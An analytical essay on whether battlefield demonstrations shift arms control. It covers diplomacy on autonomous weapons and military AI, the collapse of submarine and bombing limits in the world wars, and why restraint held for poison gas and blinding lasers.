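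The conference took place a few months after Ukraine's Hornet campaign and the Russian drone attack on Zaporizhzhia, but the published accounts don't record any government saying that events on the battlefield had changed its mind. Russia and the United States used arguments they had been making for years. The Associated Press attributes Russia's obstruction to a wish to develop such weapons with fewer restrictions, and says that the United States shares this wish. That explanation is plausible, and the wish may well have become stronger as the weapons improved. But both governments had already resisted a treaty when hardly any such weapons existed.

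### Has visible harm moved anyone?

A battlefield demonstration can also turn governments against a weapon. Campaigners have pointed to three main cases, in Libya, Gaza and Iran, but only the Libyan case involves a weapon that may have been autonomous.

In March 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that Turkish-made Kargu-2 loitering munitions were among the weapons used to hunt retreating soldiers in Libya a year earlier, and that their users had programmed them to attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not establish that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone in this way, though the report became famous as the possible first case of a machine killing autonomously. There were no identified victims and no footage comparable to the videos from Karabakh.

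The diplomatic effect was small. The CCW's previous review conference, held in December 2021, nine months after the report, ended without a mandate to negotiate. Turkey, where the Kargu-2 was made, has not voted for any of the three resolutions. Libya voted for the 2024 resolution, but so did 165 other states.

The harm in Gaza was much greater and more visible. In April 2024 the magazine +972, citing interviews with Israeli intelligence officers, reported that an AI system called Lavender had marked tens of thousands of Palestinians as suspected militants, and that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify terrorists and said its systems were tools for analysts. In both accounts, Lavender is a decision-support system and people ordered the attacks.

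Stop Killer Robots used the reports from Gaza that November to argue for a treaty. It was careful to refer to "wider military AI tools", and argued that these also eroded human control. But by its own account, a small number of heavily armed states forced the sponsors to cut back the resolution. The reports may have changed some governments' minds, but not those of the governments that could stop a treaty.

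The Iran war of 2026 produced a similar case. Maven, a system made by the American software company Palantir, helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike hit a school in the town of Minab and killed about 120 children. American officials quoted in the press blamed old intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir said there was no evidence that its software was at fault, and by late November the Pentagon had not published its findings. Maven, too, proposes targets to people, and a ban on weapons that choose their own targets would not have covered it or the missile that hit the school.

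Campaigners had been calling for a treaty on autonomous weapons since 2013, although Deen writes that the growing use of "autonomous weapons — particularly drones" in Ukraine, Palestine, Lebanon, Iran and Africa has triggered a call for one. Most of those drones had human pilots. Six of the seven governments behind the 2026 proposal had also co-sponsored the 2024 resolution, so the war in Iran can't be what first convinced them. The seventh, Panama, had voted for that resolution.

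The separate resolution on military AI is broad enough to include decision-support systems, so it might reflect the harm they cause more clearly. The Netherlands and South Korea first proposed it in 2024, the year of the Lavender reports. In December 2025 the Assembly adopted a new version, which set up informal talks in Geneva. The vote was 167 to 5, with Israel and the United States among those opposed. Yet when the Netherlands and South Korea introduced that version in the First Committee, they spoke of fast-moving technology and responsible use, and neither mentioned Gaza or any other war.

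Being attacked does not reliably make a government support limits either. The United States and Israel attacked Iran in June 2025. That November, Iran condemned the attacks in the First Committee but abstained on the autonomous weapons resolution, complaining that it lacked a clear definition and that the subject belonged in the CCW. On military AI, Iran went further and defended every state's right to develop new technologies. Iran itself makes large numbers of attack drones, and presumably did not want to give them up when its enemies had better ones.

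## Why did limits on submarines and bombers fail?

Many proposals for a treaty on autonomous weapons would let armies keep some of these weapons but restrict their use. Governments tried this approach with submarines and bombers before the Second World War. Navies could keep submarines if they spared the crews of merchant ships, and air forces could keep bombers if they spared civilians. By the autumn of 1940 both limits had collapsed between Britain and Germany.

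The political scientist Jeffrey Legro (1994) argued in *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II* that limits on weapons such as submarines and bombers held or failed depending on what each armed service already believed about the right way to fight. His explanation differs from three more obvious ones: the weapon may be too valuable to restrict, obeying the rule may take away the weapon's advantage, or one side's violation may set off the other's.

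### Stop, search and rescue

Under the traditional law of war at sea, before a warship could sink an enemy merchant ship, it had to order the ship to stop, send men across to inspect the papers and cargo, and put everyone on board in a place of safety. The merchant ship lost this protection only if it persistently refused to stop or resisted the search.

A large surface warship could do all this fairly easily, because it was fast and well armed and had room for prisoners. A submarine was slow and fragile, and its main protection was staying hidden. If it surfaced, a single shell from a merchant ship's gun might leave it unable to dive.

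A 1932 article in *Proceedings*, the journal of the U.S. Naval Institute, described the problem submarines faced. A merchant ship that saw a submarine on the horizon could probably escape, so the submarine had to approach underwater and surface close by. It then had a few minutes to order the ship to stop before losing its chance to fire a torpedo. Even if the ship obeyed, the submarine had nowhere safe to put the passengers and crew, so it could not legally sink the ship.

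Aircraft made surfacing even more dangerous. In September 1939 the German submarine U-30 stopped a British freighter, the *Fanad Head*, and British naval aircraft attacked while the submarine's men were still aboard the freighter. That December the British submarine *Salmon* surfaced and ordered the German liner *Bremen* to stop, but a German aircraft chased the submarine away.

### From three cruisers to 860,000 tons a month

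On 22 September 1914, seven weeks into Britain's war with Germany, the submarine U-9, with a crew of about 30, found three old British cruisers patrolling off the Dutch coast without a destroyer escort. It torpedoed and sank the *Aboukir*, then did the same to the *Hogue* and the *Cressy* after they stopped to pick up survivors. About 1,460 men died in roughly an hour and a half.

The sinkings were a very clear battlefield demonstration, but the law already allowed any warship to attack another without warning. The British navy responded by telling its large ships not to stop for survivors, and it worried about the safety of its harbours. The sinkings gave nobody a direct reason to drop the rules about merchant ships. A month later, when a German submarine sank a merchant ship for the first time, it stopped the ship, the *Glitra*, and let the crew take to the boats.

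Germany abandoned the rules in stages. In February 1915 it announced that it would destroy enemy merchant ships around the British Isles and might not always be able to save the people aboard. It called this retaliation for Britain's naval blockade, which it considered illegal, and warned neutral ships to stay away because British ships had been flying neutral flags. After a submarine sank the liner *Lusitania* in May, killing almost 1,200 people, American protests led Germany to restrain its captains for much of the next two years.

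The chief of the German naval staff, Henning von Holtzendorff, calculated in December 1916 that sinking 600,000 tons of shipping a month would force Britain to make peace within five months. On 1 February 1917, Germany began unrestricted submarine warfare, attacking merchant ships without warning. Submarines sank about 330,000 tons in January, 520,000 in February and 860,000 in April.

The rise in sinkings shows how valuable the submarine was and how much the rules had reduced its effectiveness. But dropping the rules explains only part of the rise, because Germany also had more submarines at sea in April, and the days were longer. Even under some restraint, submarines had been sinking more than half of Holtzendorff's target.

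The campaign then failed. The United States declared war in April, largely because of the campaign, and Britain began to group merchant ships in convoys with armed escorts. By November monthly losses had fallen to about 300,000 tons. One could conclude from 1917 that unrestricted attacks had nearly won the war for Germany, or that they had lost it by bringing in the Americans. German submarine officers tended towards the first view, while Hitler, at least in 1939, acted on the second.

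### The treaties of 1922, 1930 and 1936

According to a talk summary from Princeton SPIA, submarines and gas both had a reputation for barbarity after the First World War, but only submarines became an accepted weapon. Britain wanted to abolish submarines, but France, which had a weaker surface fleet, did not.

In Washington in 1922, Britain, the United States, France, Italy and Japan signed a treaty that banned submarines from attacking merchant ships. They recognised that submarines could not in practice do this without breaking the law. Officers who broke the rules could face trial as if for piracy. The treaty never took effect because France did not ratify it.

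The London Naval Treaty of 1930 took a softer approach. It let submarines attack merchant ships, but only under the same rules as surface warships. Under the treaty, lifeboats counted as a place of safety only if the weather was good enough and land or another ship was near. These rules settled the legal question but did not address whether submarines could follow them in practice.

France and Italy signed these rules but did not ratify them. Germany, which had not been a party, said in June 1935 that it would accept them whatever other countries did. According to Hansard (1935), the British parliamentary record, the navy minister, Bolton Eyres Monsell, told the House of Commons that Germany had agreed never to return to unrestricted submarine warfare. The Labour politician Aneurin Bevan asked whether a nation close to defeat would keep to the rules if breaking them could bring victory. Eyres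 Monsell called this "a policy of despair" that would rule out treaties with anyone.

In November 1936 the powers put the same text into a separate agreement that any state could join. Germany joined, and lagen.nu's *Procès-verbal on Submarine Warfare of the Treaty of London, 1936* (1936) lists 53 parties. Few arms control rules of the time had wider support. Bevan's doubts were too mild, because Germany and the United States both broke the rules near the start of their wars, when neither was close to defeat.

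### The rules collapse at sea

At the start of the war, Hitler gave his navy strict orders to obey the submarine rules because he hoped to avoid fighting Britain and the United States. On the evening of 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war, the German submarine U-30 torpedoed the British passenger liner *Athenia* northwest of Ireland, killing 112 people. The submarine's captain, Fritz-Julius Lemp, said he had mistaken the liner for an armed cruiser.

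Britain assumed that Germany had sunk the liner Athenia on purpose. It began arming merchant ships and telling them to report submarines by radio, defensive measures that made it harder to treat the ships as harmless civilians. German submarine officers then cited these measures when they asked for permission to attack without restrictions. By October 1939, Germany was attacking British ships largely without restrictions. Britain did not adopt unrestricted attacks until the spring of 1940.

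Here one violation clearly helped to set off others, but they followed so quickly because surfacing beside an armed ship with a radio was dangerous, and German officers already wanted to stop doing it. If obeying the rule had carried little risk, Hitler could have treated the sinking of the *Athenia* as an embarrassing mistake.

The United States moved faster still, although German attacks on merchant ships had been its main reason for entering the First World War. On 7 December 1941, about four and a half hours after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, the navy ordered "unrestricted air and submarine warfare" against Japan. Japan had had almost no time to attack merchant ships, so the order could hardly have been a response to such attacks. Holwitt (2009) argues in *Execute Against Japan* that Pearl Harbor was not the only cause, and the speed of the order suggests that senior officers had already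 considered it.

The American campaign began badly. The navy had never tested its new magnetic torpedo exploder on a live target, because it wanted to save money and keep the device secret. Torpedoes ran too deep, blew up early or hit ships without exploding, and the responsible bureau blamed the crews' aim. American submarines sank only 180 Japanese ships by the end of 1942, about as many as German submarines sank in two months of that year. They did not have reliable torpedoes until October 1943.

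In 1944 American submarines sank 603 Japanese ships. By the end of the war they had sunk 1,113 merchant ships totalling almost 4.8 million tons. Japan had started the war with a merchant fleet of about 6.3 million tons. Malnutrition spread through Japan and its overseas garrisons. After the surrender the Japanese cabinet told parliament that the loss of shipping had been the greatest cause of defeat.

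The Americans dropped the limit on submarines in December 1941, two or three years before the best proof of the submarine's value came. They were acting on expectations they could base on Germany's record in two wars, but not on their own record.

The rules on submarine warfare stayed in writing after navies stopped following them. Holwitt found that when the US Navy reissued its legal instructions in April 1944, they still required submarines to obey the 1930 treaty. The first submarine to leave Pearl Harbor on patrol had carried a letter authorising it to violate those rules. After the war, the Nuremberg tribunal found that Karl Dönitz, who had commanded Germany's submarines, had broken the rules of submarine warfare. It did not base his sentence on this, partly because the British and American navies had also attacked without warning.

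### Bombs before bombers

The first limit on bombing from the air came in 1899, before anyone could do it well. A peace conference in The Hague banned dropping explosives from balloons "or by other new methods of a similar nature" for five years. The American delegate William Crozier had opposed a permanent ban. He argued that balloons were too inaccurate to be useful at the time, but that a better aircraft might one day shorten wars.

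States renewed the ban in 1907 until a third peace conference, which never met. Airships and aeroplanes were already flying by 1907, and Germany, France, Russia, Italy and Japan did not sign. The ban had lost the support of most major military powers before any aeroplane had dropped a bomb in war, so the expected military value of aircraft was enough to weaken it.

On 1 November 1911, during Italy's war against the Ottoman Empire in Libya, the Italian pilot Giulio Gavotti dropped four small grenades by hand on Ottoman positions near Tripoli. They did little damage, and the Ottomans complained that Italian aircraft had hit a hospital. The attack showed that aeroplanes could drop bombs, but not that doing so had much military value.

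German airships and aeroplanes killed about 1,400 people in Britain during the First World War. Far more died at the front, but the raids on London caused great alarm and helped persuade the government to create the Royal Air Force (RAF) as an independent service in 1918. Its early chief, Hugh Trenchard, claimed on very little evidence that bombing's effect on morale outweighed its physical effect by twenty to one.

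In 1923 a commission of lawyers in The Hague drafted rules that allowed bombing only against military objectives, such as troops, arms factories and military railways. Crews were to leave such a target alone if they could not hit it without bombing civilians indiscriminately. No state ratified the rules. Some people rejected the idea behind them because they thought the threat to destroy cities would prevent wars or end them quickly. Others tried hard to limit bombing, and in 1938 British officials even considered giving up the naval blockade, their strongest weapon at sea, in exchange for restrictions.

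### How Britain and Germany came to bomb cities

Britain and Germany had no treaty on bombing when the war began, but they agreed to spare undefended cities and civilians. Germany bombed Warsaw heavily that September, and historians still disagree about whether the city counted as defended. The agreement between Britain and Germany held for about nine months.

The limits on bombers broke down through a series of raids, some possibly mistakes. On the night of 11 May 1940, British bombers attacked Mönchengladbach in western Germany, perhaps without authorization. On 14 May German bombers destroyed the centre of Rotterdam, and the next day the British government approved a bombing offensive against Germany. Germany did not retaliate against Britain. Hitler reportedly thought that someone had panicked or that the RAF had acted on its own.

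On 24 August, twelve German bombers missed an aircraft factory and oil refineries east of London and hit the city, killing four people. Churchill ordered retaliation, and about 100 bombers set out for Berlin. Germany began its mass raids on London on 7 September, and by the following May, bombing had killed more than 40,000 civilians in Britain.

Legro gives good reasons to doubt that the raid on London did more than give Britain an occasion to bomb Berlin, though retaliation seems the obvious cause. The raid did little damage, and Churchill may have known from intercepted messages that Hitler had forbidden attacks on the city. Churchill had also already asked in July about bombing Berlin, and had given 1 September as a planning date.

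Another theory is that Churchill wanted to draw German bombers away from British fighter bases and towards London. This fits what happened, but there is little direct evidence for it, and the fighter force was in much better shape on 24 August than two weeks later.

Experience made the disadvantages of obeying the rule clearer. In December 1939 German fighters shot down 12 of 22 British bombers in a single daylight raid near Heligoland. The RAF turned to bombing at night, when its crews could not see their targets. A British study of photographs in August 1941 found that only about one in three of the aircraft that claimed to have attacked their target had come within five miles of it. Wrage recalls in *Compliance with Aerial Bombing Norms* that American crews joked they could hit any city as long as it was big enough.

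By then Britain could obey the rule only by giving up most of its bombing of Germany, which was almost its only way to attack the country directly. In February 1942 Britain made the morale of German civilians, especially industrial workers, the main target of its bombing.

American airmen were at first committed to bombing factories by day. Over Japan, clouds and strong winds made this bombing inaccurate, and early in 1945 they turned to burning cities. The raid on Tokyo on the night of 9 March killed perhaps 100,000 people, and in August atomic bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Retaliation explains little of this, since Japan had not bombed American cities in any comparable way. The larger causes were poor accuracy and a belief in the value of destroying cities.

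Scharre and Lamberth put most weight on such practical difficulties. They write that states at first restrained their use of both weapons, but that this did not last once they found how hard restraint was in war. This account fits the British bombing campaign well but the American submarine campaign less well, because the latter had no initial period of restraint.

### Did military culture decide?

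Legro defines a military culture as an armed service's beliefs about the best way to fight. A service will prepare to use a forbidden weapon that suits those beliefs, and will treat an enemy's accidental violation as an excuse to use it. It will play down the violation if the weapon doesn't suit its beliefs.

Dönitz trained his submarine crews to attack trade aggressively, and they received instructions on the rules only on the eve of war. When news of the *Athenia*'s sinking reached Germany, Hitler and the head of the navy were convinced that no German submarine was responsible. Only Dönitz thought it might well have been one of his captains. The British navy, by contrast, believed in battleships and looked down on submarines as the weapon of weaker powers. The captain of the British submarine *Salmon* tried to stop the German liner *Bremen* lawfully, even though the troops it was carrying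 made it a legitimate target for a torpedo without warning.

The bombing case is stronger. The RAF had built its identity around bombing an enemy's homeland, whereas the German air force mainly prepared to support the army. Germany ignored British raids on its territory in May 1940, but Britain used a stray German raid in August as grounds for escalation. Churchill had doubted before the war that bombing civilians could bring victory, but by July he was calling for an "absolutely devastating, exterminating attack" by heavy bombers, after weeks of advice from an air force that had prepared for little else.

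Legro compares several theories across seven cases, two of them about gas. The cultural theory matches the outcome in all seven, while the more common view, that military organisations generally push for escalation, matches three. In *Culture and Preferences in the International Cooperation Two-Step*, Legro describes decisions about the use of force in war as "least likely cases" for a cultural theory because one would expect the threat from the enemy to matter most, so the theory's success there should count for more.

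Still, seven cases are few, and some are weak evidence. Lemp sank two more merchant ships on the same patrol and followed the rules both times, which makes his mistake look less like the product of a lawless culture. British submarines also had fewer chances to sink the wrong ship, because Britain's surface fleet had cleared much of Germany's trade from the sea. Hitler had a strategic reason to ignore the raids of May 1940, because he wanted peace with Britain.

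The American submarine force is the hardest case for Legro's theory to explain, and his article does not test this case. Its crews had never trained for unrestricted warfare. One commander, Dick Voge, wrote that the order was as startling as the Japanese attack, and that they had prepared for "an orthodox, an ethical war". By Legro's theory, such a force should have favoured restraint, but it abandoned the rules on the first day of the war. Japan's dependence on imports by sea seems to have mattered more than the submariners' habits.

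Legro can reply that circumstances do not explain everything either. Until the late 1930s Britain also expected to fight Japan, yet its navy never seriously considered a submarine blockade. This supports his argument about planning, but British submarines eventually attacked German merchant ships without warning too, and the German air force bombed London for months. Culture seems to explain who broke a limit first and which accidents became excuses better than it explains why both sides abandoned the limits.

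### What the first attacks did not reveal

The first successes of these weapons had surprisingly little effect on the limits on them. U-9's attack led navies to protect their warships differently, while Gavotti's grenades changed almost nothing. Neither attack showed how much less effective the weapons would be if they had to spare civilians. Navies learned this only when submarines began hunting merchant ships, and air forces learned it when they tried to find factories in the dark. Governments wrote the submarine rules of 1930 after navies had learned this, but they did not change the existing rule to account for it.

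A rule that allows a weapon but restricts its targets is therefore prone to fail if obeying it means giving up the weapon's main advantage. The cases do not show that every restriction on targets fails. Wrage notes that a modern aircrew can strike a single building, or even one window, and links guided weapons to better observance of limits on bombing. An air force with such weapons can spare civilians while giving up much less military effectiveness than the RAF would have in 1941.

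A rule on autonomous weapons would hamper an army more in some conditions than in others. Requiring a person to approve each target is a small burden while the radio link works. Under heavy jamming, the user might have to choose between calling off the attack and breaking the rule, much as a submarine captain did in 1939.

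## Why did restraint hold for poison gas and blinding lasers?

Britain and Germany abandoned their limits on submarines and bombers within about a year of going to war in 1939. Both also had large stocks of poison gas, but they never used it on each other's troops or cities. Fear of retaliation best explains this restraint. It doesn't explain why strong states have so rarely gassed opponents who could not retaliate, which is probably due in part to the stigma of gas. Governments banned blinding lasers in 1995, before any army had used them widely. Giving them up was easy because few armies saw much need for them.

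### The cylinders at Ypres

In 1899, at a peace conference in The Hague, states agreed not to use "projectiles the sole object of which" was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. Such shells did not exist yet, as the political scientist Richard Price notes in *A genealogy of the chemical weapons taboo* (1995). The promise applied only in wars among the countries that had made it, according to the ICRC's *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*. The same conference banned poison in war with hardly any discussion.

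France used gas first, in August 1914. Its troops threw tear gas grenades like those French police had used to catch a gang of bank robbers, but the gas drifted away in the open air. Germany feared missing out on a valuable weapon, and false reports in American newspapers about a French gas shell may have added to this fear. In October, Germany fired 3,000 shells containing a chemical irritant at British troops, with no effect. In January 1915, it fired 18,000 tear gas shells at the Russians, but the gas turned to liquid in the cold.

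On 22 April 1915, near the Belgian town of Ypres, German soldiers opened 5,730 cylinders by hand and released about 170 tons of chlorine. A breeze carried the cloud to trenches held by French and Algerian troops. Chlorine reacts with water to form hydrochloric acid, so it burned the men's lungs and eyes. It killed or injured about 6,000 of them, and many others fled, leaving a gap in the line. The Germans made little use of the gap, partly because their soldiers hesitated to walk into the gas.

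Germany argued that the attack was legal because a cylinder is not a projectile. In May a British minister told the House of Commons that the ban was "obviously" aimed at spreading gas, whatever the method (Hansard (1915)). In making its argument, Germany also ignored the gas shells it had already fired.

### How gas lost its advantage

The attack at Ypres was a battlefield demonstration that other armies copied within months. Britain released chlorine at Loos that September, but the cloud hung between the trenches and then blew back over the British. Both sides later switched to artillery shells, which depended less on the wind, and stopped pretending to obey the 1899 declaration.

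France held back a little longer. At first it forbade shells filled with phosgene or prussic acid, both much deadlier than tear gas. It allowed phosgene only in February 1916, when the battle of Verdun looked critical. The head of the French chemical services later said that France had waited for Germany to use something equally toxic. Price warns readers to treat such post-war accounts with caution.

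Armies also gave soldiers masks. Gas killed few soldiers who had protective equipment, so chemists looked for deadlier agents. Phosgene is about 18 times as toxic as chlorine, and its victims often seemed well at first, according to *Chemical Warfare Through the Ages*. By the end of the war, the two sides had fired 66 million gas shells.

In the First World War, armies used about 125,000 tons of chemical agents, which killed about 90,000 people and injured 1.3 million, according to *Trauma-toxicology*. About one gas casualty in fifteen died, or roughly one death for every 1.4 tons used. Scharre and Lamberth put gas deaths at less than 1% of the war's 17 million deaths. That total includes civilians, so the share among soldiers was somewhat higher. If about 20 million soldiers were wounded, a common estimate, gas caused about 6% of the non-fatal injuries.

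The armies that used gas evidently found it useful, although these figures make it look like a failure. *Overall View of Chemical and Biochemical Weapons* accepts that gas did not end the trench deadlock, but calls it highly effective and notes that armies used it in almost every large battle and that it made up a growing share of their munitions. A gas attack could injure people, slow down work and force a whole unit to fight in masks. But once both sides had masks and gas of their own, it no longer offered a decisive advantage.

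### The promise not to go first

Some officers wanted to keep gas after the war. General Amos Fries, who ran the US Chemical Warfare Service, thought using it was as sportsmanlike as fighting with machine guns. The service also circulated alarming stories about its own weapon, which led to a 1921 *New York Times* headline about a poison so strong that three drops would kill anyone they touched. By 1926, members of the service were playing down the danger, and the president of the American Chemical Society blamed public hostility to gas on hysteria and propaganda. Price finds this ironic because supporters of chemical weapons had produced much of the propaganda.

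The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poison gas and bacteriological weapons in war. Its wording on gas came from the failed 1922 treaty that also covered submarines. Many states declared that they would no longer be bound if an enemy used gas against them, so in practice they promised only not to use it first. They could still make and stockpile gas without limit. The US Senate did not approve the protocol at the time, and the United States joined only in 1975.

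Italy and Ethiopia had both joined the protocol, but Italy broke it by using gas when it invaded Ethiopia in 1935. The Ethiopians had no gas of their own and little protection. American officers denied that there was anything to learn from the use of gas "against a totally unprepared enemy in a colonial war", much as British officers had dismissed their own colonial experience with machine guns. This time the dismissal probably helped restraint, because foreign armies might otherwise have concluded that gas worked after all.

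Japan later used small amounts of gas in China, which also had none. According to Price, other governments ignored the reports. Yet in 1936, when there was only talk of using gas in the Spanish civil war, Britain sent diplomats to investigate and to warn against using it, even in reprisal. Gas was apparently most shocking when Europeans might use it on each other.

During the Second World War, Britain, Germany, the United States and the Soviet Union each had tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas. Britain planned to use gas if Germany invaded, mainly against captured ports, where dockworkers would have no protection. The United States considered using it in an invasion of Japan. Apart from a few incidents in Poland, which may have been unauthorised or accidental, none of these countries used gas in battle. German leaders plainly had no moral objection to gas, since they murdered enormous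 numbers of people with it in the Holocaust.

### Iraq, the 1993 convention and Syria

Egypt used chemical weapons in Yemen in the 1960s, and Iraq used them extensively in its war with Iran from 1980 to 1988. Scharre and Lamberth write that Iran used them too, but Cole, in *The Poison Weapons Taboo*, mentions only Iraqi use. Iraq also gassed its own Kurdish citizens, killing thousands in the town of Halabja in 1988.

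After other governments failed to stop Iraq from using gas, more countries than ever began developing chemical weapons. As many as 25 had programmes by the mid-1990s, according to Cole. This is the best evidence since Ypres that successful use of gas made other countries want it, although they may have been influenced as much by Iraq's impunity as by the weapon itself.

In 1993 governments agreed on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans developing, making and stockpiling these weapons and requires members to destroy their stocks under inspection. Its central principle, the "general purpose criterion", covers any toxic chemical that someone intends to use as a weapon, so an excuse like the German one about cylinders would no longer work. The Trench, a website on chemical and biological disarmament, traces the criterion to technical committees that met in the years after the Geneva Protocol.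 Members had destroyed 99% of their declared stockpiles by 2022, and the United States destroyed the last declared weapons in 2023.

The most serious violations since then were in Syria. In August 2013 an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people near Damascus. Two months later, Price (2013) argued in *Taboo or Not Taboo* that the attack was strengthening the taboo. Both sides in the civil war denied responsibility, governments and the public were outraged, and Syria joined the convention.

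Price was right about what governments said but too hopeful about what Syria would do. *Ophthalmic Manifestations of Chlorine Gas Exposure* describes chlorine attacks in Hama province in April and May 2014. Scharre and Lamberth conclude that Bashar al-Assad's government used chemical weapons both before and after it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. Still, a government that denies using a weapon is not arguing that the weapon is acceptable. In May 2024 the US State Department accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War, against Ukrainian troops, and Russia, like Syria, denied it.

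### Four explanations

Scharre and Lamberth emphasise limited military value. In 1915 armies did not know what gas could do and were desperate to break the deadlock. By 1939 they knew that using gas would bring retaliation without changing the outcome. But Germany could not judge from the experience of 1918 how well its new nerve agents would work, since they were far deadlier than anything used in the First World War. Armies also use plenty of weapons that are only moderately useful, so limited value can explain restraint only if using the weapon also has drawbacks.

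A second possibility is that armies were not ready to use gas. Legro, in his theory of military culture, attributes this to officers who disliked gas and did not train for it. Price agrees that armies were unprepared but thinks the ban was partly responsible, and cites evidence that legal restrictions helped give gas a low priority in Germany. If he is right, the protocol had an effect long before any general had to decide whether to obey it.

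Fear of retaliation and stigma are easier to separate, because they make different predictions about opponents who cannot hit back.

| Attacker and opponent | Could the opponent retaliate effectively? | Did the attacker use lethal gas? |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides, First World War | Yes, within months | Heavily |
| Italy against Ethiopia | No | Yes |
| Japan against China | No | In small amounts |
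| Britain and Germany, Second World War | Yes | No |
| United States in Vietnam | No | No |
| Iraq against Iran | With difficulty | Heavily |
| Iraq against the US-led coalition, 1991 | Yes | No |
| Syrian government against rebels | No | Yes |

Most of the cases in the table are consistent with restraint through fear of retaliation. Iraq's two wars offer the most telling comparison, because the same government made opposite choices about using gas within a few years. One American intelligence officer had expected the 1991 war to be chemical "probably from the very first hour", but Iraq did not use gas against an enemy that could have done it terrible damage in return. Heavy bombing and a very short ground war may also have made gas harder to use.

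However, opponents who had no gas usually had few masks either, so gas was both safer to use against them and more effective. The table therefore can't show how much of the pattern is due to fear of retaliation and how much to military value. The First World War also shows that the ability to retaliate does not stop gas warfare once it has begun.

Vietnam is the hardest case for either explanation. The United States had little reason to fear retaliation there, and its opponents were often in tunnels and bunkers, where gas is particularly effective. It used tear gas and herbicides but insisted that neither counted as chemical warfare. That it didn't use deadlier gases suggests that law or stigma was holding it back. Accusations that the Soviet Union used chemical weapons in Afghanistan were common during the Cold War, but Price wrote in 1995 that nobody had substantiated them.

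Cole estimates that perhaps half a dozen of the hundreds of wars and skirmishes of the twentieth century involved chemical or biological weapons. Many of the others must have pitted a state that could make gas against an enemy that could not. Some of those states would have found gas useless or a nuisance to handle, but this seems unlikely to explain nearly every case of restraint.

### Where the stigma came from

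Price traces the stigma partly to older ideas about poison. Rulers feared poison because it let a weak person kill a strong one, and they wanted to exclude a weapon they could not defend against. Michael Mandelbaum suggests instead that people evolved an aversion to toxic substances. Cole thinks both biology and culture contributed, because the disapproval is so old and widespread. The ancient Hindu Laws of Manu forbade poisoned weapons in battle, and the twelfth-century English monk William of Malmesbury looked down on archers who relied on venom instead of courage.

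Old ideas about poison cannot be the whole explanation, since they did not prevent the gas attack at Ypres. Price gives luck a large role. Nobody was tempted enough to use gas in battle between the main armies of the Second World War, and people later treated this as proof that gas was uniquely bad. At a 1990 US Senate hearing on Iraq, someone argued that chemical weapons must be reprehensible because even Hitler had not used them, but nobody present knew why he hadn't.

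If Price is right, the stigma partly resulted from restraint that had begun for other reasons. He also told BackStory, in *Segment from Rules of Engagement*, that people got used to pictures of bombed cities but never to pictures of civilians choking on gas.

### A weapon aimed at the eye

A laser can burn the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and doctors cannot repair the damage. Victims are likely to lose their central vision, which they need for reading. Binoculars and gunsights make the injury worse because they concentrate the beam. Doswald-Beck (1996), in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*, adds that any laser that dazzles people temporarily at long range will blind them permanently at a shorter range. She worked for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which led the campaign for a ban.

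By 1995 several armies were close to having blinding lasers. Human Rights Watch identified ten American programmes in *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995). The most advanced was the Laser Countermeasure System, which fitted on an M16 rifle and was meant to disable enemy optics. According to the report, the US Army said the system could burn a retina from 3,000 feet. That spring the Chinese company Norinco advertised a portable laser that could "injure or dizzy" an enemy's eyes.

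Laser weapons had almost no combat record. Britain put a dazzling laser on some warships in the early 1980s and later withdrew it. American military intelligence considered it highly probable that lasers had injured people's eyes in the Iran-Iraq war. The United States sent two types to the Gulf War in 1991 but did not use them. In January 1995 it sent three experimental lasers to Somalia, where the commander, Anthony Zinni, prohibited using them to dazzle people, according to *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* (Arkin, 1995).

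### The campaign and the American reversal

Sweden first proposed a ban on blinding lasers in 1973. When it tried again with Switzerland at a Red Cross conference in 1986, most governments thought the weapons were science fiction. The ICRC then held four expert meetings between 1989 and 1991. Opponents of a ban argued that it was better to be blinded than killed, so one meeting compared blindness with other war injuries.

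Campaigners against blinding lasers had no victims to show, so they pointed to the victims of poison gas. In 1994 the ICRC published a brochure called *Blinding Weapons: Gas 1918...Lasers 1990s?*, whose cover showed soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War. Doctors' and veterans' organisations joined the campaign. By January 1995, 25 countries supported a new protocol to the CCW, and only the United States openly opposed one.

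The American military's lawyers decided in 1988 that using lasers against people was legal. Human Rights Watch published its list of programmes in May 1995, and 51 members of Congress wrote to the defence secretary, William Perry, in July. On 31 August the Army signed a contract for its rifle-mounted laser. The next day Perry announced that the Pentagon prohibited lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness and would support negotiations on a ban. In October the Pentagon cancelled the rifle-mounted laser.

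Public pressure clearly helped restraint hold for blinding lasers, but so did their modest military value. Jan Lodal, a senior Pentagon official, said that blinding made many people uncomfortable and that there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for it. A Pentagon spokesman said the rifle-mounted laser had little real value and needed such a heavy backpack that a soldier could carry nothing else, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Laser-Gun That Blinds Ruled Out*.

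Officials have an obvious reason to belittle a weapon they have just cancelled. The Army had wanted this laser enough to plan a programme expected to cost $250 million, and an observer in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Optical warfare* blamed its cancellation on the public stigma of laser weapons. But Human Rights Watch had also concluded from many interviews that such lasers were of very limited use, since guided weapons could do most of the same jobs. The campaign would probably have failed if the generals had thought they needed the weapon.

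### What the ban still allows

CCW members adopted the protocol in Vienna on 13 October 1995, and it came into force in July 1998. It prohibits using or transferring lasers that are "specifically designed", as one of their combat functions, to permanently blind the naked eye or an eye with glasses or contact lenses (United Nations' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995)). States must also take feasible precautions to avoid blinding people with other lasers.

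The ICRC and Sweden had wanted to ban deliberate blinding itself. Britain and the United States objected that soldiers who accidentally blinded someone with a rangefinder might face war crimes charges. The compromise leaves four gaps:

- **Dazzlers.** A laser designed to blind people only temporarily is legal, although it can cause permanent harm at close range.
- **Accidents.** The ban does not cover blindness that is a side effect of a legitimate use, such as measuring distance.
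- **Optics.** Armies may use lasers against optical equipment, even though a beam aimed at binoculars can blind the person holding them. Doswald-Beck argues that this would be deliberate blinding and therefore illegal, but Arkin reads the text as protecting only the naked eye.
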